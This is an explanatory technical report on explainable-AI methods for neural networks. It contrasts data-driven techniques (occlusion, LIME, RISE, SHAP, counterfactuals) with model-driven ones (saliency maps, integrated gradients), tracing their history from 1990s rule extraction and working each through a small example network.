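# Model-driven and data-driven explanations of neural networks

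## The two kinds of explanation and where the names come from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often millions or billions of them. Neural networks classify medical scans, translate text and steer cars, but their outputs don't show users why the network produced them. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to find the reasons. Researchers take two broad approaches. They get a model-driven explanation by examining the parts of the network that produced the output, and a data-driven explanation by changing the input and observing what happens to the output, without looking inside the network.

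### What a trained network consists of

A network takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a patient's age and blood pressure. Each number is a feature. The network passes these numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes a neuron as combining the values from the previous layer linearly and computing an activation from the result. The neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum and outputs the result, which is the activation. One popular function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons between the input and the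 output are called "hidden" neurons.

Training sets the network's weights and biases. It repeatedly measures the error in the network's predictions against the right answers and adjusts each weight and bias slightly to reduce that error. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed. The network is then a function f(x; θ), where θ is the full set of weights and biases and x is the input, which varies from case to case.

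The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to determine which way to shift them. Explanations more often use gradients with respect to the input features or the activations, because these indicate what the output is sensitive to for a particular input.

All of this fits into a network small enough to check by hand:

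f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network has two input features and one hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies each feature by a weight of 1, adds the results and a bias of −1, and applies the rectified linear unit. The network's output is the neuron's activation. On the input (1, 1) the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. On (1, 0) and (0, 1) the sum and the output are both 0. On (0, 0) the sum is −1, which the rectified linear unit turns into 0. The network therefore computes a logical "and" when the features can only be 0 or 1. It also accepts values in between. For example, (0.8, 0.7) gives 0.5.

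The gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each feature, since raising either one by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. At (0, 0) it is 0 for both, because the sum is far enough below zero that a small increase in either feature doesn't change the output.

### Two ways to explain one output

Suppose someone wants to know why this network returned 1 on the input (1, 1).

One answer requires only running the network. Setting either of the two features to 0 makes the output fall to 0, so both features mattered and neither was enough alone. An explanation is data-driven if someone could build it by submitting inputs to the model and observing its outputs, without seeing θ or any activations.

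Another answer starts from the formula. The two weights are equal, so the features count equally. The bias of −1 sets a threshold. One feature at 1 only just reaches it, and two features at 1 exceed it. The hidden neuron's activation on this input was 1, and the network passed it straight to the output. This explanation is model-driven because it uses the weights, the bias and the activation.

Here the two answers agree, and each is complete enough to satisfy most people. Real networks are far too large for anybody to read off the formula or try every input, so practical methods of both kinds select and approximate. Both kinds often produce an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. With images, the scores make a heatmap laid over the picture. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of such heatmaps, defines an explanation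 map as a function that turns an input into an output of the same shape, whether the scores come from calculations run backwards through the network or from altered inputs. A reader therefore has to know how a heatmap was made to tell which kind of explanation it is.

### The 2021 survey and its six subtypes

The names "data-driven" and "model-driven" come from *Explaining the black-box model*, a 2021 survey in *Neurocomputing* by Liang, Li, Yan, Li and Jiang. It covers local interpretation methods for deep neural networks. These methods explain a single prediction, such as why a network labelled a particular scan malignant, rather than the model's overall behaviour.

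The scheme soon spread beyond computer science. In *Predicting Bulk Average Velocity with Rigid Vegetation in Open Channels*, Meddage, Ekanayake and colleagues (2022) explain it to hydrologists, whom they describe as new to explainable AI. In their account, model-driven methods examine a model's inner components, while data-driven methods track how changes in each input affect the model and require no understanding of its inner workings. Each kind has three subtypes.

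| Kind | Subtype | What the researcher works with |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Perturbation-based | Outputs before and after hiding or altering part of the input |
| Data-driven | Adversarial-based | Input changes chosen to push the model into a different answer |
| Data-driven | Concept-based | Ideas a person would recognise, such as stripes, in place of single pixels |
| Model-driven | Gradient-based | Rates of change calculated through the network's layers |
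| Model-driven | Correlation-score | Scores for how strongly inputs and internal values bear on the output |
| Model-driven | Class activation map | Activations from a late layer, weighted and added up into a heatmap |

Meddage and colleagues add that a model-driven method does not need a global interpretation of how the model works. For example, a researcher can compute a gradient through a network of a hundred layers and get one score per pixel without learning what any single neuron does. The term "model-driven" describes only where the evidence came from, so a model-driven explanation may involve little understanding of the network. Meddage and colleagues also say that model-driven methods need little computation, which is fair for a gradient but much less so for a study that traces a computation neuron by neuron.

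Three of the survey's five authors, Liang, Li and Jiang, narrowed the two definitions in a later paper, *Generating Self-Attention Activation Maps for Visual Interpretations of Convolutional Neural Networks*. In that paper, a data-driven method feeds perturbed data to a network and compares the resulting predictions, and a model-driven method evaluates the network's gradients and keeps the data points that score above a threshold. Read strictly, the second definition excludes the class activation map (CAM), which the paper names as an influential model-driven method. The original CAM uses no gradients and instead multiplies a late layer's activations by the weights that connect them to the chosen class. Under the broader definition, a method is model-driven if its explanation draws on anything inside the model. This definition includes CAM, as Liang, Li and Jiang evidently intend, and is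 the more useful of the two.

Other papers classify explanation methods under different names. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) distinguishes "macroscopic" methods, which compare variations in the input with variations in the prediction, from "microscopic" ones, which concern a model's intermediate states. This scheme places the boundary differently from the 2021 one. Gradient methods count as macroscopic, since a gradient relates an input to an output, but the 2021 scheme calls them model-driven because an exact calculation of the gradient uses the weights. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review of medical speech analysis, concludes that existing surveys show no consensus on a single taxonomy, and adopts a list of common categories without trying to propose a better one.

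### Rule extraction and the taxonomy of 1995

The distinction is much older than its current names. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers who wanted to make networks understandable mostly tried to turn them into rules, such as "if feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, then class A". In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle classified these techniques by five criteria: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, how well a technique carries over to other networks, and "translucency", meaning how far the technique goes into the network's internals. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) ranks translucency as the most important of the five because it defines an algorithm's approach.

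Decompositional techniques, at one end of that scale, extract a rule for every hidden and output neuron and then combine the rules into statements that link inputs to outputs. Pedagogical techniques, at the other end, treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle placed an "eclectic" class between the two. El Mekkaoui and colleagues say that eclectic methods examine the network's units but extract rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

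Suppose both features in the example network are 0 or 1, and any output above 0 counts as "yes". A pedagogical extractor runs the network on the four possible inputs, gets "yes" only for (1, 1), and produces the rule "if x₁ and x₂, then yes". A decompositional extractor uses the weights 1 and 1 and the bias −1 to find which combinations of features push the sum above zero, without running the network. Only both features together do, so the hidden neuron gets the rule "if x₁ and x₂, then active". The output neuron gets the rule "if the hidden neuron is active, then yes", and chaining the two gives the same rule as the pedagogical extractor's.

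With thirty yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible inputs, so a pedagogical extractor has to learn from a sample and may miss a case. A decompositional extractor avoids sampling, but it must search for sufficient conditions at every neuron, and according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues such methods assume that activations take discrete values after training. Most extraction methods also need continuous features to be cut into categories first, so the rule that both methods produced here does not cover the input (0.8, 0.7) and its output of 0.5.

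Data-driven explanation descends from pedagogical extraction, and model-driven explanation from decompositional extraction. However, rule extraction usually aimed to explain the whole network, whereas the 2021 scheme covers single predictions. The 2021 scheme also has no intermediate category. An eclectic method would count as model-driven under it because the user examines the network's units, whatever form the final rule takes.

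Both kinds of explanation had been in use for some time when the taxonomy came out in 1995. A year earlier, Baron (1994) surveyed work of both kinds in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, with one section on internal representations and another on sensitivity analysis, which he presents as a way to learn about the function a network implements. His first example comes from David Rumelhart and colleagues, who trained a network on the relationships within two invented families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. They then inspected the weights leading into the first hidden layer. One neuron had opposite weights for people in the same position in the two trees, so it evidently encoded nationality. Another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Baron argued for moving on to rules because what such studies extracted was specific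 to its domain and came with no general method.

### Model-specific and model-agnostic methods

Current work on explainable AI much more often uses a different pair of terms, model-specific and model-agnostic. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It defines model-specific methods as those that rely on information tied to an architecture, such as gradients, activation maps or attention scores, and so generally cannot be applied to another family of models without changes. Model-agnostic methods work only from how the outputs change when someone varies the inputs.

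Both kinds are widely used. Among the 305 studies that explained an already trained model, Fotopoulos and colleagues counted 163 that used visualisations, most often CAM or its gradient-based successor Grad-CAM. Another 111 used feature-relevance scores, most often from SHAP, a perturbation method that uses ideas from game theory. The more common method varies with the type of scan. Grad-CAM appeared in 19 of 46 mammography studies and SHAP in 3, while in computed tomography 50 studies used SHAP and 29 used Grad-CAM.

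In examples like these, the two pairs of terms match. Grad-CAM is both model-specific and model-driven, and SHAP in its general form is both model-agnostic and data-driven. But "model-driven" refers to the evidence behind an explanation, while "model-specific" refers to the range of models a method works on, at least in *SegClarity*, where the term covers methods tailored to particular architectures. A plain input gradient is model-driven because computing it exactly requires access to the weights, but it isn't model-specific, because it works on any model with a differentiable output, from logistic regression to a language model. Conversely, Meddage and colleagues class SHAP as data-driven in the hydrology paper but then apply TreeSHAP, a model-specific version that works only on models built from decision trees.

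The 1995 taxonomy by Andrews and his co-authors distinguished translucency, which concerns whether a method needs access to the model's internals, from portability, which concerns whether it works on many models. Later authors have conflated the two. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviews more than 50 surveys of the field, gives portability the definition that the 1995 taxonomy gave translucency. El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods to translucency on one page and to portability on another. *Explainability in transformer-based models* defines model-specific methods as those that take account of a model's structure and parameters, and doesn't mention whether they work on other models. When a paper calls a method "model-agnostic", it is therefore worth checking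 whether this means that the method doesn't use the model's internals or that it works on many models.

### Explanations from the training data

In this literature, "data-driven" and "data-centric" can also describe methods that explain a prediction by pointing to the training examples behind it. This report does not use the terms in that sense. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls these methods training-based, separates them from test-based methods, which work on the input at hand, and lists three families. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. Nearest-neighbour methods find the training examples most similar to the new input, and kernel-based methods build the explanation on a formal measure of similarity between examples.

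For the small network, a training-based explanation of the output at (1, 1) would show how θ got its values by listing the training examples that drove the two weights to 1 and the bias to −1. In the 2021 survey, "data" instead means the inputs given to the finished model, so someone who had never seen a training example could still produce a data-driven explanation.

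## How explanations are built from inputs and outputs

Most data-driven methods, including occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP, remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 published methods that work this way. They traced the differences to three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to track, and how to condense the results into scores. Because each choice can be made independently, they could create more than 60 new methods by combining the options differently. A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input that would have changed the model's decision, rather than a score for each feature.

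### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one feature at a time and scores it by how much the network's output drops. The user picks a baseline, a reference input whose values stand for absent features, and runs the network on the original input. The user then replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the network again, and restores the feature before replacing the next one.

The example network, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), hiding x₁ gives f(0, 1) = 0 and hiding x₂ gives f(1, 0) = 0, so each feature scores 1. The scores sum to 2, although the original output is only 1.

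Hiding a single pixel of a photograph rarely changes a network's output much, so users hide patches. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. They also recorded activations in a late layer, which sometimes revealed responses that the outputs alone did not. In a picture of a car, the most active group of neurons responded to the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

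### LIME and RISE

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides features in random combinations and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with this procedure:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or "superpixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
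2. Create neighbours of x by switching off random selections of parts.
3. Run the network on every neighbour.
4. Give each neighbour a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's outputs from which parts are on. Its coefficients are the scores.

Formally, the explanation ξ(x) is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

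Here f is the network, z is a neighbour of x in the form that the network accepts, and z′ is the same neighbour written as a list with a one for each part that is on and a zero for each part that is off. L is the sum of g's squared errors, each multiplied by the neighbour's weight πₓ(z), so errors near x count more. Ribeiro and his co-authors use the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which they use to cap the number of parts in the explanation at K.

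The width changes the explanation even in the example network. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), there are four on/off patterns, and the output is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. If the user includes each pattern once, measures straight-line distance and fits a linear model with a constant term, both features get the coefficient 1/(1 + a), where a = exp(−1/σ²) is the weight of a neighbour with one feature off. The coefficient is 0.98 for σ = 0.5, 0.73 for σ = 1 and 0.56 for σ = 2. It approaches the occlusion score of 1 as the neighbourhood narrows and 0.5 as it widens, and nothing about the network makes one width correct.

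No linear model can match all four outputs, because "and" is not a linear function. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the error of g on the samples and showing it to the user. The choice of parts also limits what the explanation can show. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off will not reveal that the tone was the reason.

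LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

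Because LIME approximates one model with another, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, note that it could count as a "distillation" method as well as a perturbation method. RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, skips the linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel λ in an image I as

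S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

M is a random mask of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E is the average. The score is the network's average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible. To avoid hiding isolated pixels, each mask starts as a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, which is enlarged smoothly to the size of the image and shifted at random. In one photograph of sheep, where a network had also detected a cow, the resulting map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep.

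In the example network, x₁ gets a RISE score of 0.5 if the masks hide x₂ half the time, because the output is then 1 or 0 with equal probability. The score doesn't measure how much the output changes when a feature is hidden, so a network that returned 1 for every input would give every pixel a score of 1, even though no pixel mattered. The useful information in a RISE map is how the pixels' scores compare.

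### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins a group, taken over every possible group of the others. For a network, the features are the players:

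φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The score of feature i is φᵢ, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is a weight, where n! (n factorial) is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

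*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Features are added one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

The example network's two features can be added in two orders, both starting from the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0. If x₁ is added first, the input becomes (1, 0) and the output stays at 0, so x₁ gets a credit of 0. Adding x₂ then raises the output to 1, so x₂ gets a credit of 1. In the other order, the credits are reversed. Each feature's score is its average credit, 0.5, and the scores sum to 1.

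Occlusion gave each feature 1 because it measures a feature's effect only when all the others are present. The network needs both features, so removing either one reduces the output to zero, and occlusion counts the same unit of output twice. Shapley values also include the case where the other feature is absent and adding this one has no effect. For any single order of adding the features, the credits add up to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline, so their averages do too.

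Occlusion can also understate how much features contribute. Suppose a different network returned 1 when either feature was 1. Hiding one feature at (1, 1) would change nothing, so occlusion would give both a score of 0. Their Shapley values would again be 0.5 each. The methods agree when the features contribute independently, as they do in a linear model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They proved that among explanations that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises the feature's contribution or leaves it the same. The proof takes v as given, but v depends on how the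 network's output "without" a feature is defined, and different definitions give different Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also connected their method to LIME. If M is the number of features and s the number switched on in a sample, LIME's linear fit yields Shapley values when the user drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. This version is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the fit to match both of those outputs exactly. With ten features, a sample with only one feature on has 70 times the weight of a sample with five on. LIME would give that nearly empty sample very little weight because it is far from x. The two methods can therefore give different scores from identical samples and identical network outputs.

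### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may care less about scores than about what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They find such statements by searching for an input x′ that minimises

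λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the altered one. λ sets the weight of the penalty for missing the desired output. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

In the example network, let any output above 0 mean "yes". Turning the "yes" at (1, 1) into a "no" requires lowering x₁ + x₂ from 2 to 1. If d adds up the changes in the features, then (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally close, since each involves a total change of 1. If d is straight-line distance, (0.5, 0.5) is the closest, at about 0.71. The closest "no" can therefore be reached by changing either feature completely under the first measure, but only by changing both by half under the second.

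Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. These are the results for three of the white students:

| Original GPA and LSAT | Straight-line distance | Straight-line distance, scaled | Sum of changes, scaled |
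|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.0 and 34.0 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

GPA has a much smaller range than LSAT, so without scaling, a huge change in GPA counts as a small one. This is how the search produced the impossible averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each feature by how much it varies in the data fixes this. Measuring distance as the sum of the scaled changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which shortens the explanation. Wachter and her co-authors recommend starting with this measure and refining it for the task.

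Their first search also treated race as a continuous number, although it is coded as 0 or 1 in the data, and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race, which is direct evidence that the predictions depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because changes to other inputs may have been smaller than a change of race.

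The nearest alternative may also be useless to the person concerned, for example if it involves something they cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals. They search for these with a standard gradient-based training algorithm, so their procedure needs more than inputs and outputs, despite the paper's title. Someone with access only to the outputs can search by trial and error. Running the model once on x′ shows whether it changes the decision, but not whether a smaller change would also do so.

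### Filling in a missing feature

A network with two inputs has to receive two numbers, so "removing" a feature always means replacing it with something else. The replacement can decide the result. These are the scores for the example network at (1, 1) with four different baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
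| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

With the baseline (1, 0), all the credit goes to x₂, because replacing x₁ with 1 doesn't change it. Likewise, if black stands for "missing" in an image, black pixels can't get credit, even when the object is black.

What a baseline of zero means often depends on how someone coded the data. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, the same model gives the same man a score for being male of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1. Using average values as the baseline avoids this problem, but the average of a yes-or-no feature is a value that no real person has.

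Many users therefore average over replacements drawn from real data. A marginal Shapley value takes the missing features from randomly chosen examples, whether or not they fit the features that are still present. A conditional Shapley value uses only replacements that fit. If a patient's weight is known and body mass index (BMI) is missing, the marginal version may combine a very heavy patient with a very low BMI, which the conditional version avoids.

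The two versions can differ on whether a feature matters. Suppose half the training examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and set the example network's second weight and its bias to zero, so that it returns x₁. At (1, 1) the marginal Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which the network does not use. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because in these data x₁ can be inferred from x₂. Chen and colleagues cite a real case, a mortality model that did not use BMI. Conditional Shapley values still gave BMI high importance because it correlates with features that the model did use, such as arm circumference.

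Researchers disagree about which version is better. In 2020 Covert and colleagues argued that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. In 2022 the same three researchers and Hugh Chen endorsed marginal values for learning what function the model computes, and conditional values for learning what information it depends on, including a protected characteristic that it picks up through other features. This seems the better position, because a score for a feature that the model never reads would mislead a developer looking for a bug, but an auditor looking for discrimination might want it.

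Marginal values and fixed baselines share the weakness of running the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. In the data above, (1, 0) never occurs. The original example network and the one that returns x₁ agree on both inputs that do occur, so training could have produced either. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), occlusion gives scores of 1 and 1 for the original network and 1 and 0 for the other. The scores differ only because the networks give different outputs at (1, 0), where the training data did not determine the output.

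The same problem is easier to see in images. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a user uncovers an oval region on a plain background, a classifier may classify it as a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the user may wrongly conclude that the region didn't matter.

Conditional replacements are more realistic, but users have to estimate them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone in a dataset will have exactly that height, and exact matches are even rarer when several features must match at once. Users can accept near matches, assume a standard statistical distribution or train a second model to supply the replacements. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models already trained on tables of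 data. Any error in the model that supplies the replacements becomes an error in the explanation of the original model.

### Samples and the cost in queries

The number of queries, or runs of the model, limits what a user can compute. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. In *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) call this combinatorial explosion the main challenge for attribution methods.

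| Method | Queries for n features | Queries for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 21 |
| LIME | Chosen by the user | 5,000, for example |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | Up to 1,000 × (n + 1) | Up to 21,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| Exact Shapley values, 100 baselines | 100 × 2ⁿ | 104,857,600 |

Sampling makes large inputs manageable but adds random error. In the example network, a single random order gives x₁ a score of either 0 or 1, never the correct 0.5. With ten orders the typical error is about 0.16, and with 1,000 it is about 0.016, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders. Faster versions of SHAP, such as TreeSHAP, avoid much of this computation by using the model's structure.

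The time each query takes matters as much as the number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, but needed about ten minutes for a prediction by a large image network. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, report an average of 70 minutes per explanation, even on graphics processors, for a method that fills in each hidden image patch with plausible content.

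Unequal numbers of queries also complicate comparisons between methods. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE by deleting pixels in order of importance and tracking how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell, with a lower score meaning a faster fall. On the network ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122, the model-driven Grad-CAM 0.123 and a sliding grey square 0.142. But RISE used 8,000 masks per image and LIME 1,000 samples, while the square had only 441 positions if it stayed within the picture. RISE's lead over the other two data-driven methods may be partly due to its extra queries. Even 8,000 masks were not always enough. Petsiuk and colleagues show several noisy maps and blame the sampling, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, credits RISE with "noise-free" maps.

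SHAP and LIME remain prominent despite these limits. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) describe both as leading ways to estimate how features influence complex models, but warn that such approximations can omit important aspects of a model's behaviour. The sensitivity of the scores to small changes in the input is a separate issue from sampling error.

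### Words and passages in language models

Leading AI companies generally do not release the weights of their strongest language models, so outside users who want to explain an answer have to work from inputs and outputs. The features are words, sentences or whole passages of the prompt. Since the model returns text, the user also needs a number that measures how the output changes. A common choice is the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer. The user generates the answer once, removes part of the prompt and measures how probable the same wording is now. If the company's interface doesn't provide probabilities, the user can generate many answers and count how often the original one recurs, though this takes many more queries.

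Petsiuk and colleagues applied the same idea to a model that captions images. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they tracked the probability of each word given the image and the words before it, and got one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". With a language model, the user masks the prompt instead of an image.

Suppose a model uses 20 retrieved documents to answer where a film's director was born. If one document names the director and another gives the director's birthplace, the model needs both, and occlusion would give each the full score, as with x₁ and x₂ in the example network. If two documents both state the birthplace, removing either one may change nothing, so occlusion would give both a score near zero even though the answer came from them. Shapley values would split the credit in both cases, but computing them exactly for 20 documents takes more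 than a million queries, each with a long prompt.

Removed features are also harder to replace in text. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence of a kind that was rare in the training data. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of replacement: random ones, ones that fit the remaining features, and ones that follow the causal structure of the data. Random words tend to produce nonsense, while words that fit the context may restore the meaning that the user was trying to remove. In the review "The acting was superb and I loved every minute", a likely replacement for "superb" is "wonderful". The predicted sentiment would hardly change, so "superb" would get a score near zero even if the model had relied on it. Users seldom know how the words of a text depend on one another, which the causal option requires.

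The size of the pieces affects both the amount of computation and the result. Occluding each word of a 2,000-word prompt in turn takes 2,001 queries, and the model processes about four million words. Occluding each of 20 passages instead takes 21 queries, but doesn't show which sentence in a passage mattered. A user can reduce the number of queries needed for finer detail by scoring the passages first and then dividing only the highest-scoring ones into sentences. However, if the first round uses occlusion, two passages that repeat the same fact may both score near zero, so the user won't divide either of them.

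## How explanations are built from weights and neurons

Model-driven methods fall into three groups, according to what they explain. Gradients, relevance propagation and class activation maps use the network's internals to score the input features, so their results look much like those of occlusion or SHAP. Neuron studies, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs explain the internals, such as what a neuron responds to and how it affects the output. Weight analysis describes the computation that training has stored in the network, which is the same for every input. The outputs of these methods range from heatmaps to wiring diagrams, but all three groups count as model-driven because their evidence comes from inside the model.

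### The plain gradient

The simplest way to score input features using the network's internals is to calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. Software does this by backpropagation, which works back from the output to the input, multiplying the rates of change along the way. In the example network, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), backpropagation at (1, 1) multiplies the rectified linear unit's rate of 1 by each feature's weight of 1, which gives the gradient found earlier, (1, 1).

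Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a heatmap called a saliency map. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, which gives an image I the score w · I + b. The size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score S:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

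Each pixel's score is the absolute value of its gradient, or the largest absolute value across the three channels if the image is in colour. A single backward pass produces the whole map, while occlusion needs a separate query for every patch.

A saliency map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. They gave the most salient pixels to a program that separates an object from its background by colour, then drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained on images with the objects' locations marked, while Simonyan's network was trained with only image labels.

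A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature at one point, not how much the feature contributed to the output. The scores at (1, 1) add up to 2, although the output is 1. The difference matters more where an output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

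### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the first bracket is the feature's change from baseline to input.

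In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α − 1. The neuron is inactive on the first half of the line, where the gradient is 0, and active on the second half, where the gradient is 1 for each feature. Each feature's average gradient is therefore 0.5, and each feature changes by 1, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to the change in output, f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. Scores add up to the change in output for any network whose output changes without jumps, so a feature can't score zero if it alone changed the output.

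Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points. With m = 5, the neuron is active at three of the five points, so each feature scores 0.6 and the total is 1.2 instead of 1. With m = 21, the total is 1.05. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with the change in output and to increase m if the two don't match.

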